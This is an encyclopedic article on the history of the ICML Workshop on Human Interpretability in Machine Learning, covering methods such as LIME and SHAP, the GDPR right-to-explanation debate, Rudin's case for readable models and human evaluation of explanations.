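# The ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI): its place in early interpretability research and its relation to AI safety

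## The workshop, the meetings around it and its early contacts with AI safety

The Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) was a series of one-day meetings held from 2016 to 2020 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest annual conferences in the field. It was for researchers who wanted to make machine learning models understandable to people. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and Been Kim, one of the workshop's founders, defined interpretability as the ability to explain a system or present it in terms a human understands. From the first meeting, where Zachary Lipton presented a paper on the "mythos" of model interpretability, researchers disagreed about what else the word should mean.

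Researchers in a different line of work, mechanistic interpretability, later set out to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks, largely to advance AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The two lines of work share the word "interpretability" and some people. How much else they share depends on what the workshop's members were trying to do and whom they were trying to help.

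### Models that their users cannot follow

By 2016 the most accurate model for a task was often a deep neural network or an ensemble that combined the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Such models are called black boxes because people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot follow the working in between. The organisers of the 2017 meeting wrote in ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* that black boxes offer "little comfort to decision makers", such as doctors choosing treatments, judges deciding on prison sentences and executives entering new markets. They wanted models that these people could adopt, trust and safely use, without giving up accuracy.

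One approach is to use an inherently interpretable model, meaning one simple enough to be read directly. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), in their ICML tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave an example from a 1990s health-care project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors regarded asthmatics with pneumonia as high-risk and treated them aggressively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that produced the pattern. Because the rule is one line long, a doctor can read it and remove it.

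Now suppose a lender uses a neural network with millions of parameters, and it rejects an application. Nobody can tell why by reading the parameters. But a program can rerun the network on altered copies of the application, find that it approves the loan when the applicant's debt is a third lower, and report debt as the reason for the refusal. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour produced after training. It doesn't have to show how the model works, and an explanation that is right for this applicant may be wrong for the next one.

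### The five meetings

| Year | Date and place | Organisers | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23 June, New York | Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov, Kush Varshney | Susan Athey, Rich Caruana, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang, Hanna Wallach |
| 2017 | 10 August, Sydney | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney, Adrian Weller | David Sontag, Tony Jebara, Pang Wei Koh |
| 2018 | 14 July, Stockholm | Kim, Varshney, Weller | Cynthia Rudin, Barbara Engelhardt, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg |
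| 2019 | 14 June, Long Beach (joint meeting) | Kim, Varshney, Weller and the organisers of a second workshop | James Philbin, Sanja Fidler, Bryan Catanzaro, Yisong Yue, Vittorio Ferrari |
| 2020 | 17 July, online | Umang Bhatt, Amit Dhurandhar, Kim, Varshney, Dennis Wei, Weller, Alice Xiang | Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz, Donald Rubin, Sandra Wachter, Li Xuchun |

In 2019, WHI's organisers joined with a workshop on interactive data analysis to run Human in the Loop Learning, instead of holding a meeting under the WHI name alone. ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019) describes the event as a joint effort and counts WHI's share as the fourth WHI, so the 2020 meeting was called the fifth. At the 2019 workshop, interpretability had its own slots only in the afternoon, with an hour of contributed talks followed by a discussion of California's Senate Bill 10, a law on pretrial release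 and detention.

The workshop's stated aims shifted over the years from methods towards practical use. In the first announcement, printed in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), Kim, Malioutov and Varshney were mostly interested in technique. They wrote that the advances in optimisation and Bayesian inference that had made black-box models possible could now be used for interpretable models too. The 2017 organisers kept that passage and added a mention of doctors and judges. The call for ICML (2020) had a special focus on "Interpretability in Practice", for lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals, and the speakers included two legal scholars and an official of Singapore's financial regulator.

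Very few of the 24 papers in the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) looked inside neural networks. One that did, by Victoria Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, worked with a network's internal states. Other papers presented methods for learning short Boolean rules, simplifying ensembles of trees and displaying a model's behaviour on screen, or made legal and conceptual arguments. One study compared the parts of a picture that people and networks attend to.

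The count for the following year is firmer because it draws on the abstracts in the workshop book of ICML (2017). Of nine papers, four explained existing models or processes from their observable behaviour, two offered models meant to be readable from the start, two discussed what interpretability or transparency is, and one introduced a dataset for training systems to explain their own answers. None examined the units inside a neural network. The closest was a method by Svetlin Penkov and Subramanian Ramamoorthy that explained a game-playing neural network by writing a short program to reproduce its recorded behaviour, without examining the network's internals.

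Neural networks were more prominent in 2018. *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Weller, 2018) collected 17 papers, including one on visualising recurrent networks that read electrocardiograms, one on saliency maps (pictures marking the parts of an input that most affect the output) and a benchmark for saliency methods. Other papers covered rule learners, fraud detection and the question "Interpretable to Whom?"

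### Explaining any model from the outside

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, a WHI 2016 paper, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington argued for explaining models without looking inside them. They accepted that a readable model is preferable when it is as accurate as the alternative. Often it is less accurate, and restricting engineers to readable models then means giving up a lot of accuracy. They proposed treating every model as a function that one can query but not inspect. An engineer can then replace the model without replacing the explanation tool, and can compare two quite different models in the same terms. The explanation can also use words or image regions that a user recognises, even if the model itself uses features that people can't read.

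Their own method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), works like this. To explain why a classifier marked an email as spam, the program makes many copies of the email with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. Then it fits a small linear model to the classifier's answers, with a limit on how many words it may use, and the weights on those words are the explanation. Formally, for a black box $f$ and an input $x$, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

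$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the input, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity.

At the 2017 meeting, Richard Phillips, Kyu Hyun Chang and Sorelle Friedler presented work that used LIME to explain which data points a learning system asks people to label. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee studied the scores that measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They showed that the usual scores for ensembles of trees are inconsistent, because changing a model to rely more on a feature can lower that feature's score.

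Their remedy, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for applicants who have both high debt and a missed payment, and 0 for everyone else, and that each trait occurs independently in half of all applicants. The average output is 0.25. For an applicant with both traits, learning about the debt raises the expected output by 0.25 if it comes first (from 0.25 to 0.5) and by 0.5 if it comes after the missed payment (from 0.5 to 1). SHAP assigns debt the average of the two gains, 0.375. The missed payment gets the same, and together they add up to the full increase from 0.25 to 1. Lundberg and Lee developed a fast, exact way to compute this for trees and built it into XGBoost, a widely used software library.

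Objections to these methods also came from inside the workshop. In 2018 Thibault Laugel and colleagues showed that the choice of neighbourhood matters in methods like LIME. A sample centred on the case being explained can miss the part of the model's decision boundary that is relevant to it, and the explanation then fails to describe that part. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola measured whether similar inputs get similar explanations and found that existing methods did poorly, so two nearly identical applicants could receive different reasons from the same model. Both results weaken the assumption that people can rely on a good local approximation of a model, though neither defeats the argument for flexibility.

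### The right to explanation

Another WHI 2016 paper, by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, then at Oxford, discussed the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was due to take effect in 2018. They argued that it would restrict automated decisions that significantly affect people and would in effect create a "right to explanation", allowing a person to ask why an algorithm had decided as it did. They thought this would be hard on industry but a good opportunity for computer scientists to design systems that could meet the demand.

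Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. The phrase about obtaining an explanation of a particular decision is in Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and her co-authors read this as a duty to describe in general how a system works, which a company could do before the system made any decisions. They also pointed out that the safeguards in Article 22 cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might avoid them by giving a human a token role.

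Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued the opposite in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They held that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for instance to contest the decision, and that this amounts to a right to explanation, whatever it is called. Packt Hub, a trade site, listed the paper first in the session on interpretability at the 2018 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT*).

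The EU Court of Justice largely settled the point in February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a separate right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk AI systems play in a decision.

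Goodman and Flaxman were therefore closer to the eventual law than their critics allowed, though this was not obvious from the 2016 text. The ruling is also relevant to the choice of explanation method. A program can compute what would have changed the result from outside the model, as in the lender example above. But an explanation that merely imitates the model fits the words "actually applied" less well.

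### What the fairness workshops asked for

A neighbouring series, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), was mainly concerned with the people affected by such decisions. It began two years before WHI, when Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the first meeting at NIPS, the other large machine-learning conference, in December 2014. Their call, preserved as NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, took up a White House report on big data that had warned of discrimination and of an "impenetrable set of algorithms". One of the call's questions, how to design "expressive yet easily interpretable classifiers", would also have suited WHI. The next question was whether a classifier stays accurate once the public knows which signals it uses.

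Later calls put more weight on checking a system than on understanding it. In *3rd Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2016), the organisers asked for "meaningful explanations", but they also asked whether one can prove how an algorithm behaves without revealing the algorithm, which would allow accountability without transparency. The call for FAT/ML (2018) added a question about what evidence would satisfy someone other than a model's creator that the model works as intended.

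A statement of principles from the same circle was more specific about who explanations were for. In *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, Diakopoulos, Friedler, Arenas and colleagues wanted developers to be able to explain decisions to end-users "in non-technical terms" and to give people harmed by a decision some way to seek redress. They also advised developers to consider a directly interpretable model. WHI's organisers wrote instead about the comfort of the decision maker. An explanation that helps a loan officer decide whether to trust a score may be of no use to an applicant who wants to contest it.

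The two series nonetheless drew on the same people. Hanna Wallach, whose talk at the first FAT/ML meeting is preserved in Microsoft's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, was an invited speaker at WHI 2016 and helped to organise FAT/ML that autumn. She returned to WHI in 2018 with a paper on trust and sat on the panel. Friedler, another FAT/ML organiser, had a paper with Phillips and Chang at WHI 2017, which appears in *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, edited by Kim, Malioutov and colleagues (2017). The three presented it again at FAT* the next year. Barocas led the 2019 discussion of the California bill with Peter Eckersley. In 2018 the two workshops were part of a single "federation" on fairness, interpretability and explainability, along with two other workshops on explainable AI (IJCAI, *Workshops*, 2018).

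### Contacts with AI safety

Another ICML workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, took place in New York on the same day as the first WHI. Its topic was whether a system that has worked well in the past will continue to do so. Its six organisers included Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared two days earlier. They wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", and chose robustness, adaptation and monitoring as their themes. They did not include interpretability as a theme, although monitoring might seem to call for it.

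Percy Liang of Stanford and Adrian Weller of Cambridge both helped to organise the Reliable Machine Learning workshop in 2016, and Liang was an invited speaker at WHI on the same day. Weller joined WHI's organisers in 2017 while continuing to help run Reliable Machine Learning, and the two workshops were held on consecutive days in Sydney. The two communities could therefore meet easily, but it is harder to find the concerns of one in the other's programme. Weller's talk at WHI 2017 was about transparency, including settings in which it can do harm, with connections to privacy, economics and game theory. The talk's abstract does not mention the long-run behaviour of advanced systems.

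Krakovna is the clearest case of one person working on both interpretability and AI safety. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. Her WHI 2016 paper with Doshi-Velez was about recurrent neural networks, which read a text step by step and carry a long list of numbers forward as memory. They combined such a network with a hidden Markov model, a simpler system that moves between a small number of distinct states. In one version they trained the Markov model on the network's internal states, so that a reader could see which state the network was in at each point of the text. In others they used a small network to fill the gaps in the Markov model's performance. They found that the two parts learned complementary information. Their stated aim was to find the causes of good and bad predictions, which is an ordinary aim for a WHI paper and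 does not depend on any view about dangerous AI.

Six months later, Krakovna reported on the NIPS conference for the institute. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) counted a workshop on interpretable machine learning, which Kim had helped to organise, as AI safety, but placed it among the near-term issues. Krakovna wrote that another workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, "also covered long-term problems". She then described six NIPS papers relevant to long-term safety. Four were about learning what people want or accepting human control, two were about exploring without disaster, and none came from the interpretability workshop. One of the six was by Lipton and colleagues, and she thanked Lipton for comments. A line in a conference report is weak evidence of what a whole field thought, but Krakovna had just published on interpretability and was looking for safety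 research to praise. A year later, the call for a NIPS symposium on interpretable machine learning listed "Safe AI and AI Ethics" among its topics but did not specify which problems that meant.

Varshney had gone further and written a theory of safety with a place for interpretability in it. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) he defined safety in terms of harmful outcomes: a system is safer the lower the risk of such outcomes, and the less uncertainty there is about that risk for want of knowledge. Ordinary machine learning minimises an average, the loss over $m$ training examples:

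$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(h(x_j), y_j)$$

Here $h$ is the model, $x_j$ an input, $y_j$ the right answer and $L$ the penalty for an error. Varshney thought this was enough for something like a streaming service, which makes millions of low-stakes recommendations. It is not enough for a medical diagnosis or a prison sentence. The training examples may come from a different population than the people the model will be used on, rare cases may be missing, and a defendant gets one sentence rather than an average over many.

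He then took four strategies from safety engineering and looked for their equivalents in machine learning. A safety reserve, like the extra strength in a bridge, becomes a training objective that goes beyond average accuracy. Failing safely becomes handing difficult cases to a human. Procedural safeguards become good design of the software around the model. Interpretability belongs to the fourth strategy, inherently safe design, in which an engineer removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when helium replaces hydrogen in an airship. A person who can read a model can find and remove the places where it relies on an accident of the data, such as the asthma rule.

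Varshney, a founder of WHI, thus gave interpretability a role in safety in the workshop's first year. But he was concerned with predictive models that had learned the wrong pattern, in settings where a person could inspect the model before relying on it. His remedy works best for models short enough to read. For a large neural network, it provides a goal but leaves open how to achieve it.

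## What interpretability means and whether it is needed: the disputes of 2016 to 2019

Varshney proposed reading a model and removing what is wrong with it, which assumes that people know which models they can read. At the first WHI, Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, argued that researchers had not agreed which models those were. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that papers called models interpretable without defining the word. Researchers also wanted interpretability for different reasons, some to trust a model, some to find causes in data and some to check that decisions were fair. A claim that one model is more interpretable than another therefore means little unless its author defines the term. Lipton had made an earlier version of the argument in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015), where he doubted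 that a short summary could explain a complex model, since people often build complex models to express what they can't state concisely.

### Lipton's two families of interpretability

Lipton did find one thing that the different motives had in common. Researchers usually score a model using only its predictions and the right answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something that the score leaves out. A company that uses a model for hiring wants productive employees, but it also wants to act ethically and legally, and it can't easily write those goals into the training objective. Trust can also mean more than confidence that a model is accurate, which a good enough test score provides without any interpretation. A police department might trust a model to forecast crime accurately but not to allow for racial bias in the data.

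One of his examples was the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk, which he took from Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In effect, the model estimated

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, \text{usual care})$$

and for these patients usual care often meant intensive care. A hospital deciding whom to treat at home needs a different quantity:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, \text{sent home})$$

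The records contain little evidence about this, because doctors usually admitted asthmatics. Testing the model on patients held back from training doesn't help. Those patients received the same care, so predictions based on the misleading pattern still count as correct.

Lipton divided the proposed kinds of interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation. He distinguished three kinds of transparency:

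- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and step has a meaning of its own, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training reaches a unique solution, but there was no such guarantee for deep networks.

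Post-hoc explanations include verbal reasons, saliency maps and similar past cases. Lipton noted that people are interpretable only through explanations like these. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can check them against what happened in her brain.

These distinctions undermine the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so reproducing one prediction from a model with 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 multiplications. A neural network with five inputs and a single layer of three units has only 22 parameters, and a person could compute its prediction by hand in minutes. The weights of a linear model can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.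 And to match a deep network's performance, engineers often have to give a linear model heavily processed inputs that mean little to a reader. A network with millions of parameters is still unreadable, but a model's type reveals little about its interpretability unless one also knows its size and inputs.

Lipton's main worry about post-hoc explanations was that developers might optimise them to placate people. He described a system in which one model plays a game and another, which was trained on explanations from human players, explains the first model's strategy. The training did not check whether an explanation matched the actual reason for a move, so the explanation could be plausible but false. Lipton compared this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has sometimes disguised racial discrimination. He was also wary of transparency, because a hospital might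 win doctors' trust with a readable model but provide worse care than it could have with an opaque one.

### Incompleteness and the five cases

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) agreed that there was little consensus and complained that researchers relied on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". Their definition depends on what a human understands but leaves open what counts as understandable. They wanted experiments to settle that question, and much of the paper is a plan for those experiments.

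"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that not every system needs to be interpretable. Explanation is unnecessary if a bad result has no significant consequences, or if a system is so well studied and validated in real use that people trust it despite its imperfections. The paper's examples are ad servers, mail sorting by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. Lives depend on collision avoidance, so high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

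In their view the need comes from incompleteness, a gap between the goal given to a system and what people really want from it. They distinguished this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position that combines several sensors is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and reason about the error. If a bank wants a fair lending model and can't fully define fairness, there is no error bar for the missing part. They gave five cases:

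- Scientific understanding: a researcher wants knowledge, and nobody can fully specify knowledge as an objective.
- Safety: nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so nobody can test them all.
- Ethics: an idea of fairness may be too abstract to put into code, or a bias may be one that nobody thought of beforehand.
- Mismatched objectives: the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system may be designed to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.
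- Trade-offs between objectives: two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, conflict in ways that people may have to judge case by case.

Mismatched objectives are also a central concern of AI safety. In their first paragraph, Doshi-Velez and Kim cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which discusses systems that exploit flaws in the objectives people give them. The agenda is one of three references for safety as a goal beyond accuracy, and another is a paper Varshney co-wrote. Doshi-Velez and Kim didn't cite the agenda again, and they took their examples of mismatched objectives from medicine and car engineering. The two groups described the problem similarly but had different systems in mind.

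It is less clear whether an explanation can close such a gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim claimed only that explanations are one way to make the effects of the gap visible, and even that depends on what the reader already knows. If the cholesterol system were a short list of dosing rules that didn't mention side effects, a doctor would notice the omission only if she already knew that patients stop taking drugs that make them ill. Similarly, doctors could explain the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. Once a reader notices a problem, someone still has to correct the model or its objective. The problem is harder in AI safety, because the dangerous situation may be one that neither the designer nor the reader has imagined. If developers choose explanations by how much users like them, as Lipton feared, users' approval becomes another stand-in for the real goal.

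### The debate at NIPS 2017

Researchers discussed these disagreements publicly at a NIPS symposium in Long Beach, California, in December 2017. The proceedings list Andrew Gordon Wilson, Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard, Rich Caruana and William Herlands as organisers. They wanted to bring together work on causality, safe AI, social science and scientific discovery that researchers often considered in isolation. In the symposium's abstract, they used self-driving cars as their example of safety. They thought black-box models would not suffice for these cars because people need to understand "their rare but costly mistakes". None of the 25 papers in the proceedings has AI safety in its title, though several are about interpreting deep networks.

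Caruana, Hanna Wallach and Lipton, who had all spoken at the first WHI, took part in a panel, according to NeurIPS's *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017). Lipton also contributed a paper, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), against the popular argument that models must be interpretable because doctors won't accept a neural network's diagnosis. He asked what exactly they won't accept. If people want a lending system to understand what a loan is, he wrote, no method of interpretation can help, because the model has no such understanding to reveal.

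The symposium also held a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability. NeurIPS's programme entry, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), lists three debaters. *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, refers to four speakers and places Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, on the negative side. One reader of the post linked to what he believed was a video of the debate, and another summarised the arguments.

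According to that summary, LeCun mainly argued that testing matters most in the end. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Drug developers test in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die. LeCun took a similar position on theory at the same conference, arguing in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He later applied the view to medical AI in *AI in Healthcare*, an article from Nabla, a company that sells software to doctors. He said there that the answer lies in testing and clinical trials "more than explainability". A good trial measures what happens to patients, and it doesn't depend on an expert noticing that something looks odd.

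Caruana replied with the pneumonia project, which he had worked on in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues reported that the neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum of the patient's features. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The team nevertheless chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct how the network handled asthma, such as removing asthmatics from the data and retraining, but they didn't know which other patterns of the same kind it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, for example, the network might recommend sending them home.

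Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model called a GA2M:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $g$ converts the predicted risk to a scale on which contributions add up. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature $x_j$, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ is a coloured grid for a pair of features. A doctor can look at every part and redraw any that seems wrong. With data on 14,199 patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. The GA2M had also learned that a history of chest pain or heart disease lowers the risk of death. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) thought that these patients, too, probably got faster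 and more aggressive care, and that the old network had learned the same thing without anyone knowing.

The two sides were partly talking about different tests. A test on held-back records would miss the error in Caruana's example, because those records repeat whatever was misleading in the training data. LeCun's standard was the clinical trial, in which doctors act on the predictions and see what happens. A large enough trial could have exposed the asthma error, but only by sending asthmatics home and finding that more of them died. A trial can also miss harm to a small group, and its result holds for only one use of the model. Caruana pointed out that an insurer predicting its costs would be right to count asthmatics as low-risk.

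His own story is also evidence against relying on reading alone. The readable rules of the 1990s revealed the asthma problem, but none of them covered chest pain or heart disease. A team that fixed the asthma rule and trusted the rest would not have known that the neural network's predictions were wrong for these patients too. The team could use the rules to decide what to look for, but still needed evidence about how patients would fare.

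### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, an invited speaker at WHI in 2018, thought much of the field was working on the wrong problem. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in final form in 2019, that people who make high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of adding explanations to black boxes.

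She called it a myth that an interpretable model must be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful features such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting those errors. Her best-known example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was just as accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, the chance of at least one error on a form is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%.

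Rudin also argued that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and a judge can't tell which. Even a close match can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. Someone could build an imitation that uses race and makes nearly the same predictions, then wrongly conclude that the original uses race. Rudin thought the news organisation ProPublica had made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias.

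This argument is strong against methods such as LIME, which explain a model by building an imitation of it, but it doesn't apply to every post-hoc explanation. The explanation in the earlier lender example, that a smaller debt would have led to approval, can be exactly true without replacing the model. Rudin's other complaint, that explanations leave out too much, fits this case better. She showed that saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" could look essentially the same for one picture of a dog. The maps showed which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

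The usual reply is that some tasks have no accurate simple model. Rudin conceded that a high-stakes task might require a black box but said she had never encountered such a task. The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* disagreed, saying that inherently interpretable models can't adequately handle many real problems. It cited an argument that doctors must use whatever produces the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* raised another objection, which goes back to Lipton. It noted that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argued that even decision trees and rule lists need explaining.

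Rudin's later work made the disagreement about accuracy more precise. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) accepted that neural networks do better on raw data such as images, sound and text, but argued that researchers can build networks with interpretable parts without losing accuracy. Some of these networks, for instance, compare a region of a picture with regions of known examples. People can see more of such a network's reasoning than an ordinary one's, but they can't work through it by hand as they could with three rules about age and past crimes.

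Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argued that simple models are likely to suffice when outcomes are very noisy, because many different models then reach about the same accuracy and some of them are likely to be simple. For example, two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release, and no model can predict both correctly from those records. Whether a photograph contains a chair, however, is fixed by the image, so more complex models can keep getting more accurate. Rudin put language in the same category as images and acknowledged that extremely complex networks dominate both fields. Her case is therefore strongest for the doctors and judges whom WHI's organisers had in mind. Large language models have no readable substitute of comparable ability.

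## Testing explanations on people, from simple models to Distill's pictures

Rudin's case for readable models assumes that people make better use of a model they can read. That is a claim about people, so arguments about models can't settle it. In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim described three levels of testing, which differ in the resources they require and in what a good result proves.

### Three levels of evaluation

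Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on the real task, with the people who do that task. To find out whether a system's explanations help doctors, researchers check whether doctors who use them make fewer errors when diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted researchers to compare the system's explanations with ones written by people. A good result is strong evidence because the test measures performance on the task the system was built for. But experts' time is expensive, and a result about diagnosing pneumonia may not hold for another task.

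Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but gives them a simplified task. Researchers can recruit lay people, who cost less than doctors, and can study general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. The results apply to a doctor at a bedside only if the simplified task preserves what matters in that setting.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher chooses a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a list, and shows that a new method scores better on it. This costs little and needs no ethics approval, but it shows only that the method does well on the stand-in. Unless someone has checked that people understand five rules better than ten, we don't know whether a program that shortens lists helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought this kind of evaluation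 most appropriate after experiments on people had validated the measure. Simplified experiments depend on real applications in the same way, because only those can show which simplifications are safe.

One human-grounded test is forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. Suppose a model of apartment prices adds \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot. It prices one apartment at \$1,000,000, and a second apartment has one more bathroom and 200 more square feet. Someone who understands the model adds \$350,000 and \$200,000 to the first price and predicts \$1,550,000. If another person predicts \$1,400,000, her error is \$150,000 even if the apartment later sells for \$1,400,000, because the test measures only how well she understands the model.

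### Where people and networks look

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), a paper at the first WHI, compared people with neural networks that answer questions about photographs. These networks compute an attention map, a set of weights that determines how much each region of the photograph contributes to the answer. The map can look like an explanation.

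To get similar maps from people, the team showed online workers a blurred photograph with a question and had them sharpen the regions that would help to answer it. About 800 workers produced maps for nearly 60,000 question-photograph pairs. The team checked the maps by asking other people to answer the questions from the partly sharpened photographs. With maps from the best version of the task, these people were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the original photographs, so the sharpened regions contained nearly everything needed to answer the questions.

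The team ranked the regions in each map by weight and compared the rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relation. Maps from different people had an average correlation of 0.62, while the best network's maps had a correlation of only 0.26 with people's. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer did better, at 0.50, but mainly because its maps and the workers' maps both concentrated on the middle of the picture. When the team kept only the human maps without this bias, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the network's to 0.11.

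The networks therefore weighted different regions from the ones people chose, though the question had some influence on them. Their maps could still be good explanations, because a network may get the right answer from a part of the background that people ignore, and a map that showed this accurately would score badly. The study measured how closely networks resemble people, and it would take a separate experiment to find out whether the maps help anyone.

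### Apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and colleagues (2018) ran that kind of experiment on simple models. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The only differences were whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw how much each feature added to the price or saw the model as a black box. The amounts for bathrooms and floor area in the example above come from the two-feature model.

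The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who used a model guessed what price it would predict for each apartment, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. As the team expected, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though the average participant would have been more accurate by accepting the model's predictions unchanged.

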